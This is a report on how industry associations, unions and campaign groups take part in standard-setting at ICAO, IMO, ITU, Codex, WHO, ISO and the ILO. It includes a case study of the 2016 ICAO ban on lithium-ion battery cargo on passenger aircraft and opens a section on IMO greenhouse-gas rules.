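# How non-state organisations shape technical standards inside intergovernmental bodies

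## How outside organisations take part in intergovernmental standard-setting

An intergovernmental body is an organisation whose members are states. Several of these bodies, mostly United Nations agencies, write technical standards, which are specifications, limits or test methods meant for uniform use worldwide. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets rules for what an airliner may carry and how crews operate it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) does similar work for ships, the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for radio and networks. Some of these standards bind the governments that have accepted a treaty. Others are voluntary, though trade law or a buyer's contract can make them hard to ignore.

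Governments hold the votes in nearly all of these bodies. Industry associations, companies, trade unions, professional societies and campaign groups attend as observers, meaning participants without a vote, whatever title the body gives them. They submit papers, speak in meetings and send experts such as engineers or toxicologists to the small groups that write the text. An industry association represents companies with a commercial stake in the rule. A safety group (a non-profit, a professional association or a union) takes part mainly to reduce harm, although it may have other interests, as a pilots' union does in its members' pay and hours.

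Influence is harder to record than attendance because it means causing an outcome that would not have happened without the organisation. Suppose a manufacturers' association proposes a limit of 30 units and the committee adopts it. The association may have persuaded the committee, or it may have anticipated the figure governments were about to choose. To tell which, an investigator has to ask what seat the association held, what it contributed that nobody else had, what changed in the text afterwards, and whether some government would have pressed for the same change anyway.

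Judging an organisation's influence by whether the result would have differed without it can miss influence that several organisations share. If two associations could each have secured a change alone, removing just one of them would not have altered the result, so each scores zero even though together they decided it. Treating close allies as a single organisation is a sensible remedy. An organisation can also have influence that leaves no mark on a text, for example by keeping a proposal off the agenda.

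### From proposal to national law

A technical rule usually begins as a short written proposal to add a subject to a committee's work programme. Governments write most of these proposals. At the IMO, an outside organisation can also write one, but it needs a member state as co-sponsor. At Codex, a government or an existing committee prepares the project document that opens new work. The first useful step for an outside organisation, which has no vote, is therefore to find a supportive government.

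The body then assigns the subject to a group of specialists. ICAO calls this group a panel and the ITU calls it a study group, while the IMO and Codex set up working groups that meet in person or exchange drafts by correspondence. Observers can join most of these groups, where their lack of a vote matters less. The group's members want workable text, and many delegations have neither test results nor a finished draft, so a participant who brings either saves the others a good deal of work.

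The text then goes up to a committee of governments, whose chair seeks consensus. Consensus means that the text is adopted without a vote because no participant sustains an objection. It is weaker than unanimity, since a delegation with doubts may stay silent. An observer can speak against the text, but in an intergovernmental committee its objection alone does not prevent the chair from declaring consensus, so it has to persuade a government to take the objection up.

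Only governments can formally adopt the standards. At ICAO, two thirds of the Council, the smaller body of states that runs the organisation between assemblies, must vote for a new standard in the annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of all member states register disapproval. Under the tacit acceptance procedure in the IMO's main treaties, the parties adopt a technical amendment by a two-thirds majority, and it enters into force on a fixed date unless enough of them object before then. Codex prefers consensus but can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast.

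Finally, each government writes the rule into its own law, or cites it there. ICAO's members may depart from a standard if they notify ICAO of the difference. Outside organisations have another chance to influence the rule at this stage, because national regulators hold consultations, courts hear challenges, and industry often supplies the training and testing that compliance depends on. A company that lost the argument at the international meeting can still ask its own regulator for a delay.

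### Consultative status and observer seats

Consultative status is an intergovernmental body's formal recognition of an outside organisation, which may then attend meetings, speak and submit papers but not vote. The model comes from Article 71 of the United Nations Charter, which allows the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 states, to consult non-governmental organisations. ECOSOC set out the present rules in *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (July 1996). They distinguish consultation from participation without a vote, which the Charter provides for states outside the Council and for the UN's specialised agencies. ECOSOC called this distinction "fundamental" and ruled out giving non-governmental organisations the same rights as those states and agencies (1996, para. 18).

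ECOSOC grants three grades of status. General status goes to organisations concerned with most of the Council's work, and ECOSOC (1996) requires them to show "substantive and sustained contributions" to UN aims. Special status goes to organisations competent in a few of the Council's fields, and a roster lists those that can help from time to time. Organisations with general status may propose agenda items and circulate statements of up to 2,000 words, while those with special status may circulate statements of up to 500 words. Organisations in both grades report on their activities every four years.

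A committee of 19 member states examines applications for consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), and any member can delay an application by asking further questions. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about fifteen years before gaining status in 2022. ECOSOC charges no fee. It writes few technical standards itself, but its status also gives non-governmental organisations access to other bodies, such as the UN forum in Geneva that writes vehicle regulations.

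Under the IMO's own entry test, set out in its *NGOs*, an applicant needs considerable expertise, the capacity to contribute, a "truly international" membership that usually covers more than one region, and no access to the IMO through an organisation already admitted. The last condition steers firms into associations, since a shipowner whose association has been admitted does not qualify separately. Applications are due by 1 March, and the IMO Council, made up of 40 elected states, considers them once a year in the summer. The Assembly, in which all 176 member states meet every two years, must approve the Council's decisions.

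IMO's *Relations with Non-Governmental Organizations* (2023) gives the full list of 89 organisations that the Assembly approved in December 2023. Most of them represent businesses or maritime professions. Only eleven are environmental, conservation or animal-welfare groups, counting the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which also has governments as members.

In July 2025 the IMO Council admitted four more organisations in full and three provisionally for up to two years, according to IMO's *Council, 134th session (C 134), 7 to 11 July 2025* (2025). In December the Assembly adopted a new resolution on IMO relations with non-governmental organisations. One of the newcomers, the seafarers' welfare charity ISWAN, has confirmed that the Assembly approved its application. The seven additions bring the total after the December 2025 Assembly to 96, provided that no other organisation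 joined or left after the 2023 count. IMO's public guidance still gives 89.

In July 2026 the IMO Council considered 12 new applications and admitted four organisations, according to *IMO Council, 137th Session, 6* (2026), a record by the ship managers' association InterManager. The IMO lists the same four: an electric-boating association, a Danish research centre for zero-carbon shipping, the coalition SEA-LNG and, provisionally, The Ocean Foundation. Several recent entrants promote a particular fuel or propulsion system, including a nuclear shipping group and an ethanol alliance admitted in 2025, while the IMO was negotiating which fuels ships may burn. The long-standing lighthouse and navigation-aids association IALA may leave the non-governmental group. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that its change from a non-governmental to an intergovernmental organisation was nearing completion,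 which would put its dealings with the IMO under different rules.

The IMO reviews consultative status and requires holders to contribute substantially. In 2023 it withdrew the status of the International Ocean Institute and sent a spill-control association a final reminder of its obligations. Removal can be difficult, however. Marine Link's *Organizations in Consultative Status with IMO* (2003) reported that the Council had decided that June to withdraw status from Greenpeace, a Latin American institute of maritime law and the International Bar Association, subject to the Assembly's final decision. Two decades later, the bar association was not on the list, but Greenpeace and the institute were, with their original years of admission, 1991 and 1995, which suggests that the decision never took effect for them.

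Consultative status lets an organisation take part in the IMO's work in many ways. The shipowners' association BIMCO writes in *Inside the IMO* that it reads the papers, consults its members, submits documents (often jointly with other associations or with member states) and speaks in the debates. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, reports in *NI at IMO* that it has two senior captains who attend nearly all the committees, sub-committees and working groups. The status is free, since the Council dropped the idea of charging fees in July 2025. The expense is the time of people like these captains, which favours organisations whose members earn money from shipping.

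Codex, which the UN's food and health agencies founded in 1963, admits observers on similar terms. The same rules apply to a federation of food manufacturers and a breastfeeding charity. Organisations that already have formal status with either parent agency qualify. Others must be international in structure, represent their field, and have existed for at least three years. Observers receive the working documents, send in written comments, join electronic working groups and speak when the chair invites them. An observer that neither attends a meeting nor comments for four years can lose its status.

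The World Health Organization (WHO) sorts the outside organisations it works with into four categories: non-governmental organisations, private-sector entities, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions. These categories are set out in the Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2016 after long argument over corporate money and conflicts of interest. WHO classes an organisation as private-sector if businesses control it or it acts mainly for them, even when it is formally a non-profit. Staff check each organisation for conflicts of interest before they agree to work with it.

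WHO's nearest equivalent to consultative status is "official relations". The Executive Board grants it to non-governmental organisations, international business associations and foundations that have worked with WHO for at least two years and have agreed a three-year plan for further work. These organisations may attend meetings of the governing bodies and make statements at the chair's invitation. Individual companies are not eligible. WHO is the only body described here that excludes whole industries by name. It refuses all engagement with the tobacco and arms industries, and a separate tobacco-control treaty has its own safeguard against cigarette makers.

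### Invited experts at ICAO

ICAO keeps a list of international organisations that it may invite to suitable meetings, rather than granting them graded status. Those invited may attend and speak as observers. The International Air Transport Association, which is the airlines' trade body, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations regularly attend meetings, including those of the Air Navigation Commission, the group of technical experts that prepares standards for the Council.

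The more valuable seat for an outside organisation is on one of the specialist panels that ICAO's Air Navigation Commission sets up on subjects such as flight operations or dangerous cargo. Both states and international organisations may nominate members. Nominees serve as independent experts, though in practice they remain aware of who employs them. Panel members from outside organisations help to write the draft standard, argue over figures and see objections early enough to answer them. However, a panel can only recommend a text. The commission reviews it, ICAO sends the draft to governments and selected organisations for comment, and the Council decides.

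### Paying members at the ITU

Companies and other organisations can take part in drafting at the ITU by paying to join one of its three sectors, which cover radio, standardisation (ITU-T) and development. These sector members pay CHF 31,800 a year for either the radio or the standardisation sector, and CHF 7,950 for development. The higher fee is half the contributory unit of CHF 63,600 that ITU set for 2026 and 2027. Companies in the poorest countries can join for CHF 3,975 under certain conditions.

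Associates pay CHF 10,600 to take part in a single study group. The fee for small firms is CHF 3,975 in developed countries and CHF 1,987.50 in developing countries. Universities pay CHF 3,975, or half that in developing countries, for access to all three sectors.

The rights that come with the fee depend on the type of membership, as ITU's *Membership categories* sets out. Sector members may attend every ITU-T study group, submit proposals, serve as editors and chair the groups. Associates can edit texts and act as rapporteur, the person who steers work on one question, but only in the study group they have chosen. The highest post academic members can hold is chair of a working party. Of the three, only sector members take part in the final decision.

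Outside organisations that join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as sector members have less say over its standards than its advertising implies. In a brochure, the ITU promises them "final approval on all standards" together with governments. Most standards from ITU-T, its standardisation arm, go through a fast-track procedure in which sector members can object. But if a disagreement remains at the end, the study group can still approve the text as long as no more than one government present opposes it. Where a draft has regulatory or policy implications, the ITU uses a slower procedure in which only governments decide. Sector members also have no vote at the ITU's treaty conferences.

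Governments also have a say in which organisations join. The ITU sends each application to the telecommunications authority of the country where the applicant is based. At the end of 2025, seven applicants to the development sector were still waiting for clearance from their governments, according to ITU figures. They included firms in Iraq, India and the United States, and a Cameroonian organisation called Safety for Humanity. A campaign group at odds with its own government therefore faces an obstacle to joining even if it can afford the fees.

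Not-for-profit international organisations can ask the ITU Council to waive the fee. In July 2026 the ITU wrote to the exempt organisations about renewal for 2028 to 2031, asking for proof of legal status, a list of members, an annual report and a description of past work with the ITU (ITU, 2026). The waiver is reciprocal, so the organisation must invite the ITU to its own meetings free of charge. This suits another standards body better than a campaign group that holds few technical meetings.

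### ISO, a federation that governments do not run

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental federation of national standards bodies, one for each country, based in Geneva. Some of these bodies are government agencies, while others, such as the British Standards Institution, are private. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has treated ISO as a non-governmental organisation since 1961 and lists it alongside Friends of the Earth and the cruise lines. ISO's sister organisation for electrical standards, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), works in much the same way.

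This report covers ISO alongside the intergovernmental bodies because governments have given its texts legal weight. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, except where a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. The European Union goes further and cites particular standards in support of its laws, so that a manufacturer who follows one is presumed to have met the legal requirement. ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) reports that about 3,400 European documents are cited in this way, and that some 40% of them are identical or nearly identical to ISO or IEC publications. ECOS, a coalition of environmental groups that works on standards, led the study for a forum that the European Commission convenes.

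Outside organisations usually take part in ISO through their national standards body. This body holds the country's vote and runs a "mirror committee", which follows the work of an ISO committee and settles the national position. Companies, laboratories, ministries and charities can all ask to join, on terms that each country sets. The national body also nominates the experts who draft standards in ISO's working groups. A draft international standard passes if two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A company has no vote of its own, but a multinational can influence several countries' votes because its subsidiaries may sit on mirror committees in each country where it does business. According to an internal ISO assessment that ECOS cites, consumer interests make up less than 1% of the stakeholders recorded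 in ISO's technical bodies.

An international organisation can bypass the national route and apply to a committee as a liaison organisation, an outside body that may comment and contribute experts without a vote. There are three categories:

- Category A organisations contribute to the work of a whole committee or subcommittee. They receive its documents, attend its meetings and nominate experts to its working groups.
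- Category B organisations ask only for reports on the work.
- Category C organisations contribute to a particular working group and stay at that level.

The national members of each committee vote on applications to take part, so an organisation interested in five committees has to apply five times. Committees have turned down ECOS, the European Trade Union Confederation and the small-business association SBS. ISO's rules set no deadline for putting an application to the vote, so an applicant can miss the stage at which comments still count. Cost is also a barrier for consumer groups, which have no products to sell and need grants to cover an engineer's hours, while a company can treat those hours as an investment in a standard that will help sell its products.

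ECOS was one of the organisations refused, so it has an interest in the matter. But the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC were supporting members of the same study, so it is hard to dismiss the study as a rejected applicant's complaint. The contrast with Europe also rests on rules rather than opinion. European law recognises a handful of organisations that speak for consumers, workers, the environment and small firms. These may join any CEN or CENELEC committee without applying and give a formal opinion on drafts, but they lose both rights when CEN or CENELEC hands the drafting to ISO or IEC. The joint ISO and IEC committee that writes standards for artificial intelligence works under the same international rules.

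### A seat on a national delegation

These entry tests do not apply to people whom a government names to its own delegation. The government submits a list of names, and the body checks that the right ministry has signed it. The list may include company staff, academics, union officers or campaigners. In shipping, some governments leave much of the work to the private companies that run their ship registers.

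An adviser on a national delegation has more rights than an observer. The adviser can attend sessions that are closed to observers, draft text in the country's name, speak from its seat if the head of delegation agrees, and cast its vote on instructions. The adviser pays no fee, and other governments do not review the appointment. But the government sets the delegation's position and can drop the adviser before the next meeting. An adviser who disagrees with the position has to keep quiet or leave.

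Influence is hardest to measure when people from outside organisations serve as advisers on national delegations. An observer's paper carries the organisation's name, but text written by an adviser is submitted as the country's proposal, and the official record seldom shows who wrote it. The two roles also work well together, since an association can speak as an observer while employees of its member companies advise several governments at the same meeting. Lists of participants, where a body publishes them, often name employers and are the best evidence available, though they show only who was present and not what anyone did.

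### The International Labour Organization, where employers and workers vote

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that writes treaties on working conditions, is an exception to nearly everything above. Each member state sends four voting delegates to the annual International Labour Conference: two for the government, one for the country's employers and one for its workers. The government must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations, and the Conference can refuse a delegate if the government did not follow this rule. Delegates vote individually, so a country's worker delegate often votes against its government.

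The ILO's main instruments are Conventions, which bind the states that ratify them, and Recommendations, which are guidance. Committees draft both, and committee votes are weighted so that governments, employers and workers have equal strength. Final adoption requires two thirds of the votes cast in the full Conference. Employers and workers together hold half the seats there, so governments cannot normally adopt a text alone when both groups oppose it. Delegates adopted the 2019 Convention on violence and harassment at work by 439 votes to 7, with 30 abstentions.

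The negotiations over platform work, meaning jobs such as ride-hailing and food delivery that people find through an app, show how this arrangement works in practice. When the Conference opened the subject in June 2025, the workers' group wanted a binding Convention, while the employers' group wanted only a Recommendation. The governments' votes were therefore decisive, and the committee settled on a Convention supplemented by a Recommendation. The Conference placed the second round, on the detailed text, on its agenda for June 2026. The employers' group had lost on the form of the instrument but kept its seats and votes for that round.

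Among non-state organisations, only the workers' and employers' groups have voting rights at the ILO. An association of delivery riders outside the major union federations, or a research charity that studies delivery platforms, has to seek observer status, as outside organisations do at other intergovernmental bodies. It can also try to persuade the workers' or employers' group to include its points in their speeches.

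| Body | Way in | Right to speak | Right to draft | Right to vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOSOC | Consultative status, in three grades | Yes, within limits that depend on the grade | Written statements only | No |
| IMO | Consultative status | Yes | Yes, through papers and working groups | No |
| ICAO | Invitation to meetings, or nomination of a panel member | Yes | Yes, on panels | None in the Council or Assembly |
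| ITU-T | Sector member | Yes | Yes, in all study groups | A part in approving most standards; none on regulatory texts or treaties |
| ITU-T | Associate | Yes, in one study group | Yes, in one study group | No |
| ITU-T | Academia | Yes | Yes, in all study groups | No |
| Codex | Observer status | When the chair invites | Comments and working groups | No |
| WHO | Official relations | When the chair invites | No general right | No |
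| ISO | National standards body | Yes, for the national body | Yes, as a nominated expert | A share in the country's single vote |
| ISO | Liaison, category A or C | Yes, in the committee (A) or working group (C) | Yes, through experts | No |
| Any intergovernmental body | Seat on a national delegation | Yes, with the government's leave | Yes, in the country's name | Only as the government instructs |
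| ILO | Employers' or workers' delegate | Yes | Yes | Yes, one vote each |

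## Lithium batteries on passenger aircraft at the International Civil Aviation Organization

The ICAO Council banned lithium ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft on 22 February 2016, about four months after ICAO's own panel of specialists had voted against a ban. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), a federation of pilots' unions, had first proposed the ban in 2009 (IFALPA 2016). The International Coordinating Council of Aerospace Industries Associations (ICCAIA), which represents aircraft makers such as Boeing and Airbus, joined the call for a ban in 2015.

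Both organisations had full seats on the Dangerous Goods Panel, which maintains the Technical Instructions, ICAO's manual on which hazardous cargo may fly and how shippers must pack it. According to the trade report *ICAO gets working on 2021 rules*, the panel's working group in October 2018 brought together 15 states, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), ICCAIA and IFALPA, with seven other organisations as observers. The members whom IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA nominate can vote on the panel's recommendations. Battery makers had no vote, but their industry association, PRBA – The Rechargeable Battery Association, could speak and submit papers. It supplied at least four for the October 2015 meeting, according to ICAO's *DGP/25 Information Papers*.

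### Why a cargo hold cannot stop a battery fire

Lithium ion batteries, the rechargeable kind found in phones and laptops, contain one or more cells. The liquid electrolyte in each cell is flammable, unlike the water-based electrolyte in ordinary batteries. If a defect, an impact or outside heat brings a cell to about 200°C, reactions inside it start to produce more heat and the temperature climbs out of control, a process called thermal runaway. The cell sprays out burning electrolyte and gas and heats its neighbours until they do the same.

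Passenger aircraft carry Halon 1301, a gas that suppresses fires in the hold. Halon puts out flames but does not cool the battery cells, so heat keeps passing from one to the next. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) showed this with a standard cardboard shipping box of 100 cells, replacing one cell with a heater. Thermal runaway destroyed every cell within 45 minutes (Webster, Maloney and colleagues, 2016, *Summary of FAA Studies Related to the Hazards Produced by Lithium Cells*). When the engineers repeated the test and flooded the chamber with Halon, the flames went out, but runaway spread at the same speed and again destroyed the whole box.

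The FAA then moved to a Boeing 727 freighter, with the airflow set as in an in-flight emergency. The engineers loaded 5,000 cells at half charge, either on the main deck, which on freighters has no extinguishing gas, or in the belly hold, which had Halon as on a passenger aircraft. For comparison, they burned a similar load of alkaline and nickel batteries, which did not feed the fire, according to FAA's *2013 Fire Safety Highlights* (2013). On the main deck, lithium ion cells raised the ceiling temperature to about 810°C, and the engineers had to stop the test after 57 minutes to save the aircraft.

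Results were better in the belly hold. When a fire started beside the cartons, Halon put it out before any lithium cell caught. When a heater simulated a single failing cell, thermal runaway destroyed about 1,200 cells in an hour, but Halon kept the flames down and the smoke stayed inside the hold. On that result alone, one could have argued that passenger aircraft could cope with such fires.

Later tests on the escaping gas greatly weakened that argument. Cells in thermal runaway give off hydrogen, and Webster and colleagues found that it took a Halon concentration of 8.6% to prevent the gas mixture from exploding. A hold gets 5% at first and 3% for the rest of the flight. In a loaded Boeing 737 hold, the engineers ignited the gas from six fully charged cells in one test and from 20 half-charged cells in another. Each time, the pressure rose by 1.2 pounds per square inch and dislodged the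 hold's pressure-relief panels. Halon can then leak out, and a smouldering fire can flare up again. The test conditions were ideal for an explosion, so a real shipment might need more cells to do the same damage. But Lowy (2016) notes in *UN panel agrees to ban battery shipments on airliners* that a single cargo container often holds tens of thousands of cells.

The FAA also tested whether limiting the state of charge, meaning how full a battery is when it ships, would reduce the danger. Engineers put four cells in a row next to a heater. At 50% charge, thermal runaway destroyed all four, and at 40% it destroyed two. At 30%, the first cell released some gas but did not go into runaway. At full charge, the first cell exploded, which scattered the heat and spared the rest. The test covered one common type of cell, and Webster and colleagues caution that other types might need a limit below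 30%. A low charge also does not protect a shipment against a fire that starts elsewhere.

### Three meetings, 2014 to 2015

ICAO dealt first with lithium metal batteries, the non-rechargeable type found in watches and pacemakers, which burn more fiercely than rechargeable ones. When the FAA tested these cells in the 727's belly hold, it had to end the test early, and a gas explosion then blew the cockpit door off its hinges. FAA staff presented the results of their full-scale tests to the Dangerous Goods Panel in late 2013, when the panel was considering a proposal to ban lithium metal batteries as cargo on all aircraft.

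Opponents said that the reported fires had involved counterfeit or badly packed batteries, so a ban would stop only honest shippers. They also worried about the effect on hospitals and places that freighters do not serve. Supporters replied that handlers can damage a properly packed box, and that a fire elsewhere in the hold can ignite it. IFALPA's nominee was the only member to support banning the batteries from freighters as well as passenger aircraft. Battery industry representatives said their members would adapt if ICAO banned the batteries from passenger aircraft. The panel could not agree and accepted an offer to continue the discussion at the FAA's test centre in Atlantic City.

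ICAO's *International Multidisciplinary Lithium Battery Transport Coordination Meeting* (2014) lists the participants at the February 2014 meeting, who came from eight states, the airlines, the express carriers and the industries concerned. ICCAIA, which represents aircraft manufacturers, sent one person each from Boeing, Airbus and Embraer, and the pilots' federation IFALPA sent one pilot. Two trade associations sent five people to represent battery makers, including three from Panasonic. Under its terms of reference, the meeting was to seek an acceptable level of risk and "the least possible burden" on the battery industry.

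ICCAIA told the meeting that manufacturers had designed and certified their aircraft's fire protection for general cargo, not for lithium batteries. The Dangerous Goods Panel had assessed each package on its own, and nobody had checked whether the aircraft could survive a fire in the batteries. ICAO had repeatedly asked the battery industry for shipment and failure figures to judge how likely a fire was, but the industry could supply estimates only for Japanese manufacturers. ICAO staff reminded the industry that without these figures the organisation had to assume the worst.

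In April 2014 the panel's working group agreed to forbid lithium metal batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the Council approved the change, effective 1 January 2015. While reviewing the change, the Air Navigation Commission also raised concerns about lithium ion batteries.

Lithium-ion batteries became the main subject at the Cologne meeting in September 2014. Airbus argued that they posed a fire risk similar to that of lithium metal batteries and deserved priority because passenger aircraft carried so many of them. The participants agreed that a fire involving significant quantities of lithium batteries could overwhelm an aircraft's fire suppression system and destroy the aircraft. They recommended a 30% limit on charge as an interim measure, according to ICAO's *Report of the Second Meeting of the International Multidisciplinary Lithium Battery Transport* (2014). An association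 of Japanese battery makers had presented tests in which cells at 30% charge produced smoke but no spreading fire.

In spring 2015 ICCAIA, with IFALPA's support, asked the panel's working group to keep dense shipments of lithium ion batteries off passenger aircraft until safer packaging existed. IFALPA submitted a separate paper asking for the same restriction on freighters. Pierobon and Jackman (2015) report in *Dangerous Goods* that the working group took up neither request and instead set up a group on packaging standards. In July Boeing advised airlines directly not to carry the batteries in the holds of passenger aircraft.

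The third coordination meeting, in Montreal later that month, agreed that a safe package would have to prevent dangerous flame or fragments from escaping, keep its outside below a set temperature, and keep flammable gas within limits. According to ICAO (2015), the participants recommended that each airline assess the risk for itself until such packages existed. Boeing and Airbus still favoured prohibiting battery shipments on passenger aircraft.

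### The panel rejects the ban

The Dangerous Goods Panel voted on the ban in Montreal on 28 October 2015. Officials described the secret ballot to the Associated Press, whose reports give two counts. Inside Logistics' *Panel rejects battery flight ban* has 10 to 7 against the ban, while Claims Journal's *UN Panel Rejects Rechargable Battery Ban on Air Shipments Despite Fire Risk* (2015) has 11 to 7. The difference is Germany's vote, which one official said was a no but the agency could not confirm.

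The United States, Russia, Brazil, China, Spain, IFALPA and ICCAIA voted for the ban. The Netherlands, Canada, France, Australia, Italy, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom and IATA voted against it. Non-state organisations cast three of the 17 or 18 votes. They narrowed the margin but did not change the result, since states alone would have rejected the ban by 9 or 10 votes to 5.

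According to *Battery Ban Recommended* (Jackman, 2016), which drew on the panel's report, most panel members believed that a lower charge and smaller shipments would make the risk acceptable without the damage to trade that a ban would cause. They feared that a ban would lead more shippers to send batteries undeclared, and they wanted each airline to decide for itself. Supporters of a ban answered that an airline cannot judge the risk if it does not know how many batteries are on board. Payload Asia noted that the panel's new limits on small, undeclared packages applied to each shipment, not to the whole aircraft. Some members also doubted that every airline could assess the risk without guidance, which ICAO had not yet written.

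The panel recommended limiting lithium ion batteries shipped by themselves to 30% charge on both passenger and cargo aircraft. PRBA had asked for a 55% limit. It argued that cells lose charge in storage, so a cell that left the factory at 30% could run down far enough in a hot warehouse to be damaged, and that a single limit did not suit every type of battery. The FAA's experts agreed that the safe level depended on the type, but told the panel that thermal runaway had not spread in most of the cells they had tested at 30%.

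At least one airline, KLM, had also argued against the ban, in a presentation to a lower-level ICAO panel, an official told Lowy. The Dutch and French members of the Dangerous Goods Panel later voted against the ban. KLM and Air France belong to the same holding company. KLM may have persuaded the Dutch government, or the Dutch regulator may have reached the same view on its own.

### The Commission and the Council overrule the panel

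Officials expected the panel's recommendation to stand. On 4 November the Council's president, Olumuyiwa Benard Aliu, called the 30% limit a prudent step that would still let batteries travel quickly around the world (ICAO, 2015). The decision then passed to the Air Navigation Commission. States nominate its 19 members, but the members act independently, and industry representatives can take part in its meetings, according to the air traffic controllers' federation (IFATCA, *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*).

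In late January 2016 the Commission voted to recommend banning the batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft. PRBA called this "an unprecedented departure from ICAO's procedures" and complained that the Commission had overridden the specialists. But the Dangerous Goods Panel was only one of the three panels that reviewed the issue, along with those for flight operations and airworthiness. Its members specialise in packing and shipping rules, while the manufacturers' argument was about what an aircraft can withstand, which is closer to the work of the other two panels. That probably helps explain why the Commission reached a different conclusion, although ICAO did not publish its reasoning with the decision.

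The Council adopted the ban on 22 February, effective from 1 April until a packaging standard was ready. In its announcement, ICAO (2016) named the aircraft manufacturers' and pilots' associations as the measure's "most vocal advocates" but did not say how the 36 states on the Council had voted. The Technical Instructions bind any state that has not notified ICAO of a difference, although Lowy calls the decision non-binding.

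The ban covers batteries shipped by themselves as cargo, not those inside a laptop or in a passenger's bag. Freighters could still carry them at up to 30% charge. IFALPA had lobbied the Council unsuccessfully to include freighters, and complained that they could carry unlimited quantities. Since 2006, fires had destroyed three freighters carrying lithium batteries and killed four pilots. Investigators suspected that the batteries had started the fires or made them worse, but could not prove it.

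### What the pilots and manufacturers contributed

The FAA's tests were indispensable, and they were paid for by a government agency. By late 2013 most members of the panel, including opponents of a ban, accepted that they could not ignore the full-scale results on lithium metal. In October 2015 the panel also had test results for lithium ion and heard from the FAA's experts, but it still voted against a ban. The data showed that the hazard was real but did not settle whether a 30% limit was an adequate response.

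The panel also outvoted the United States, three weeks after the US government first publicly backed the ban. That was in early October 2015, when an FAA official called the risk "immediate and urgent", as Lowy reported at the time. US support may have mattered more on the Council, but there is no public vote tally to confirm this.

The United States also had an unusual reason to seek an international rule. In 2012 Congress had passed a law, requested by the industry, that barred the Transportation Department from regulating air shipments of lithium batteries more strictly than ICAO unless a crash could be shown to have started with batteries, and fire usually destroys that evidence. American safety campaigners therefore had to persuade ICAO before they could get a stricter rule at home. Once ICAO acted, the department could prepare its own ban.

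Airlines also helped by acting voluntarily. Nearly 30 had stopped accepting bulk shipments by October 2015, which made a ban less costly and showed that passenger airlines could manage without the business. This does not explain the decision, however, because IATA voted against the ban, and a ban would change the conduct only of carriers still accepting batteries.

IFALPA, the pilots' federation, pressed for a ban for seven years but repeatedly lost when it acted without the manufacturers. Its 2009 proposal did not produce a ban, and its attempts to include freighters failed in 2013, 2015 and 2016. ICAO did ban lithium metal and lithium ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and both bans followed warnings from ICCAIA, the manufacturers' body, about what a cargo hold could withstand. For freighters, ICCAIA asked only for better packaging. The comparison is imperfect because passenger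 aircraft carry far more people, and because battery makers could accept a ban more easily while they could still ship on freighters.

ICCAIA could speak with authority about the design limits of the aircraft. Boeing's engineers had analysed the FAA's data and found that pressure from venting cells could force Halon out of a cargo hold faster than the hold's designers had allowed for. After Boeing and Airbus had warned their customers, an airline that kept carrying the batteries would have had trouble defending itself after a crash, and so would its regulator. A ban also served the manufacturers' own interests because it put the burden on shippers, whereas the Cologne meeting had also asked manufacturers to consider battery fires when they designed new aircraft.

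If IFALPA had not been involved, ICCAIA and the United States could probably have brought the same proposal, though perhaps later, since in 2015 the US government was backing a ban that the pilots had proposed. Without ICCAIA, the Commission would have had to overrule its panel with the support of only a pilots' federation and a minority of states, which seems much less likely. The manufacturers' support therefore looks like the most important contribution by any non-state organisation, although it would have had little influence without the FAA's tests.

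### The packaging standard and the rules in 2026

The ban was meant to be temporary, and ICAO expected the packaging standard by 2018. SAE International, a private body that writes engineering standards, formed a committee in March 2016 at the Commission's request. The committee had about 200 members by 2022 (Ferguson, Chanson and Lemankiewicz, *Status of SAE G-27 Lithium Battery Packaging Performance Committee*, 2022). Doug Ferguson of Boeing, who had represented ICCAIA at the 2014 meetings, co-chaired it with Claude Chanson of the battery association Recharge.

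SAE International issued *Performance-Based Package Standard for Lithium-Ion Cylindrical Cells as Cargo on Aircraft* in October 2024, six years late. The standard sets out a test in which technicians heat one cell until it goes into thermal runaway and check whether the package contains the effects. It covers only cylindrical lithium-ion cells up to the 21700 size (21 mm across and 70 mm long), which excludes the flat cells used in phones. In September 2024 SAE was still working on companion documents on heat and flames from outside the package, according to the FAA's *SAE G27 Committee Update*. No government body has adopted the standard, so shippers have no legal duty to use it, as the packaging company Americase notes in *The New SAE G-27 Packaging Standard and Beyond*. In 2025 ICAO still listed packaging standards and guidance on airlines' risk assessments among the controls it needed.

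The interim ban on shipping lithium ion batteries by themselves as cargo on passenger aircraft therefore remains in force in 2026. On freighters, these batteries may be no more than 30% charged unless the states concerned approve a higher level. According to ICAO, the panel agreed in November 2023 to extend the 30% limit to batteries packed in the same box as equipment, such as a spare battery with a power tool. The extension became mandatory on 1 January 2026 and also allows a higher charge if the state of origin and the airline's state approve.

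ICAO has since turned to battery fires in the cabin. At its 2025 Assembly, South Korea called for a global effort against them (ICAO, 2025). Since 27 March 2026, passengers may carry no more than two power banks each and may not recharge them in flight (Batteries International, 2026). The Air Navigation Commission revised the proposal for these limits before the Council approved it.

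## Greenhouse-gas rules for ships at the International Maritime Organization

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, and governments have looked to the International Maritime Organization (IMO) to limit them since the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Industry associations regularly change the text of other environmental rules there, using much the same methods as the aircraft manufacturers did against lithium batteries. They have had less success in the meetings on greenhouse gases, where governments have settled the main questions by vote. Campaigners argue that the industry has still slowed the work, partly through company employees who sit on national delegations.

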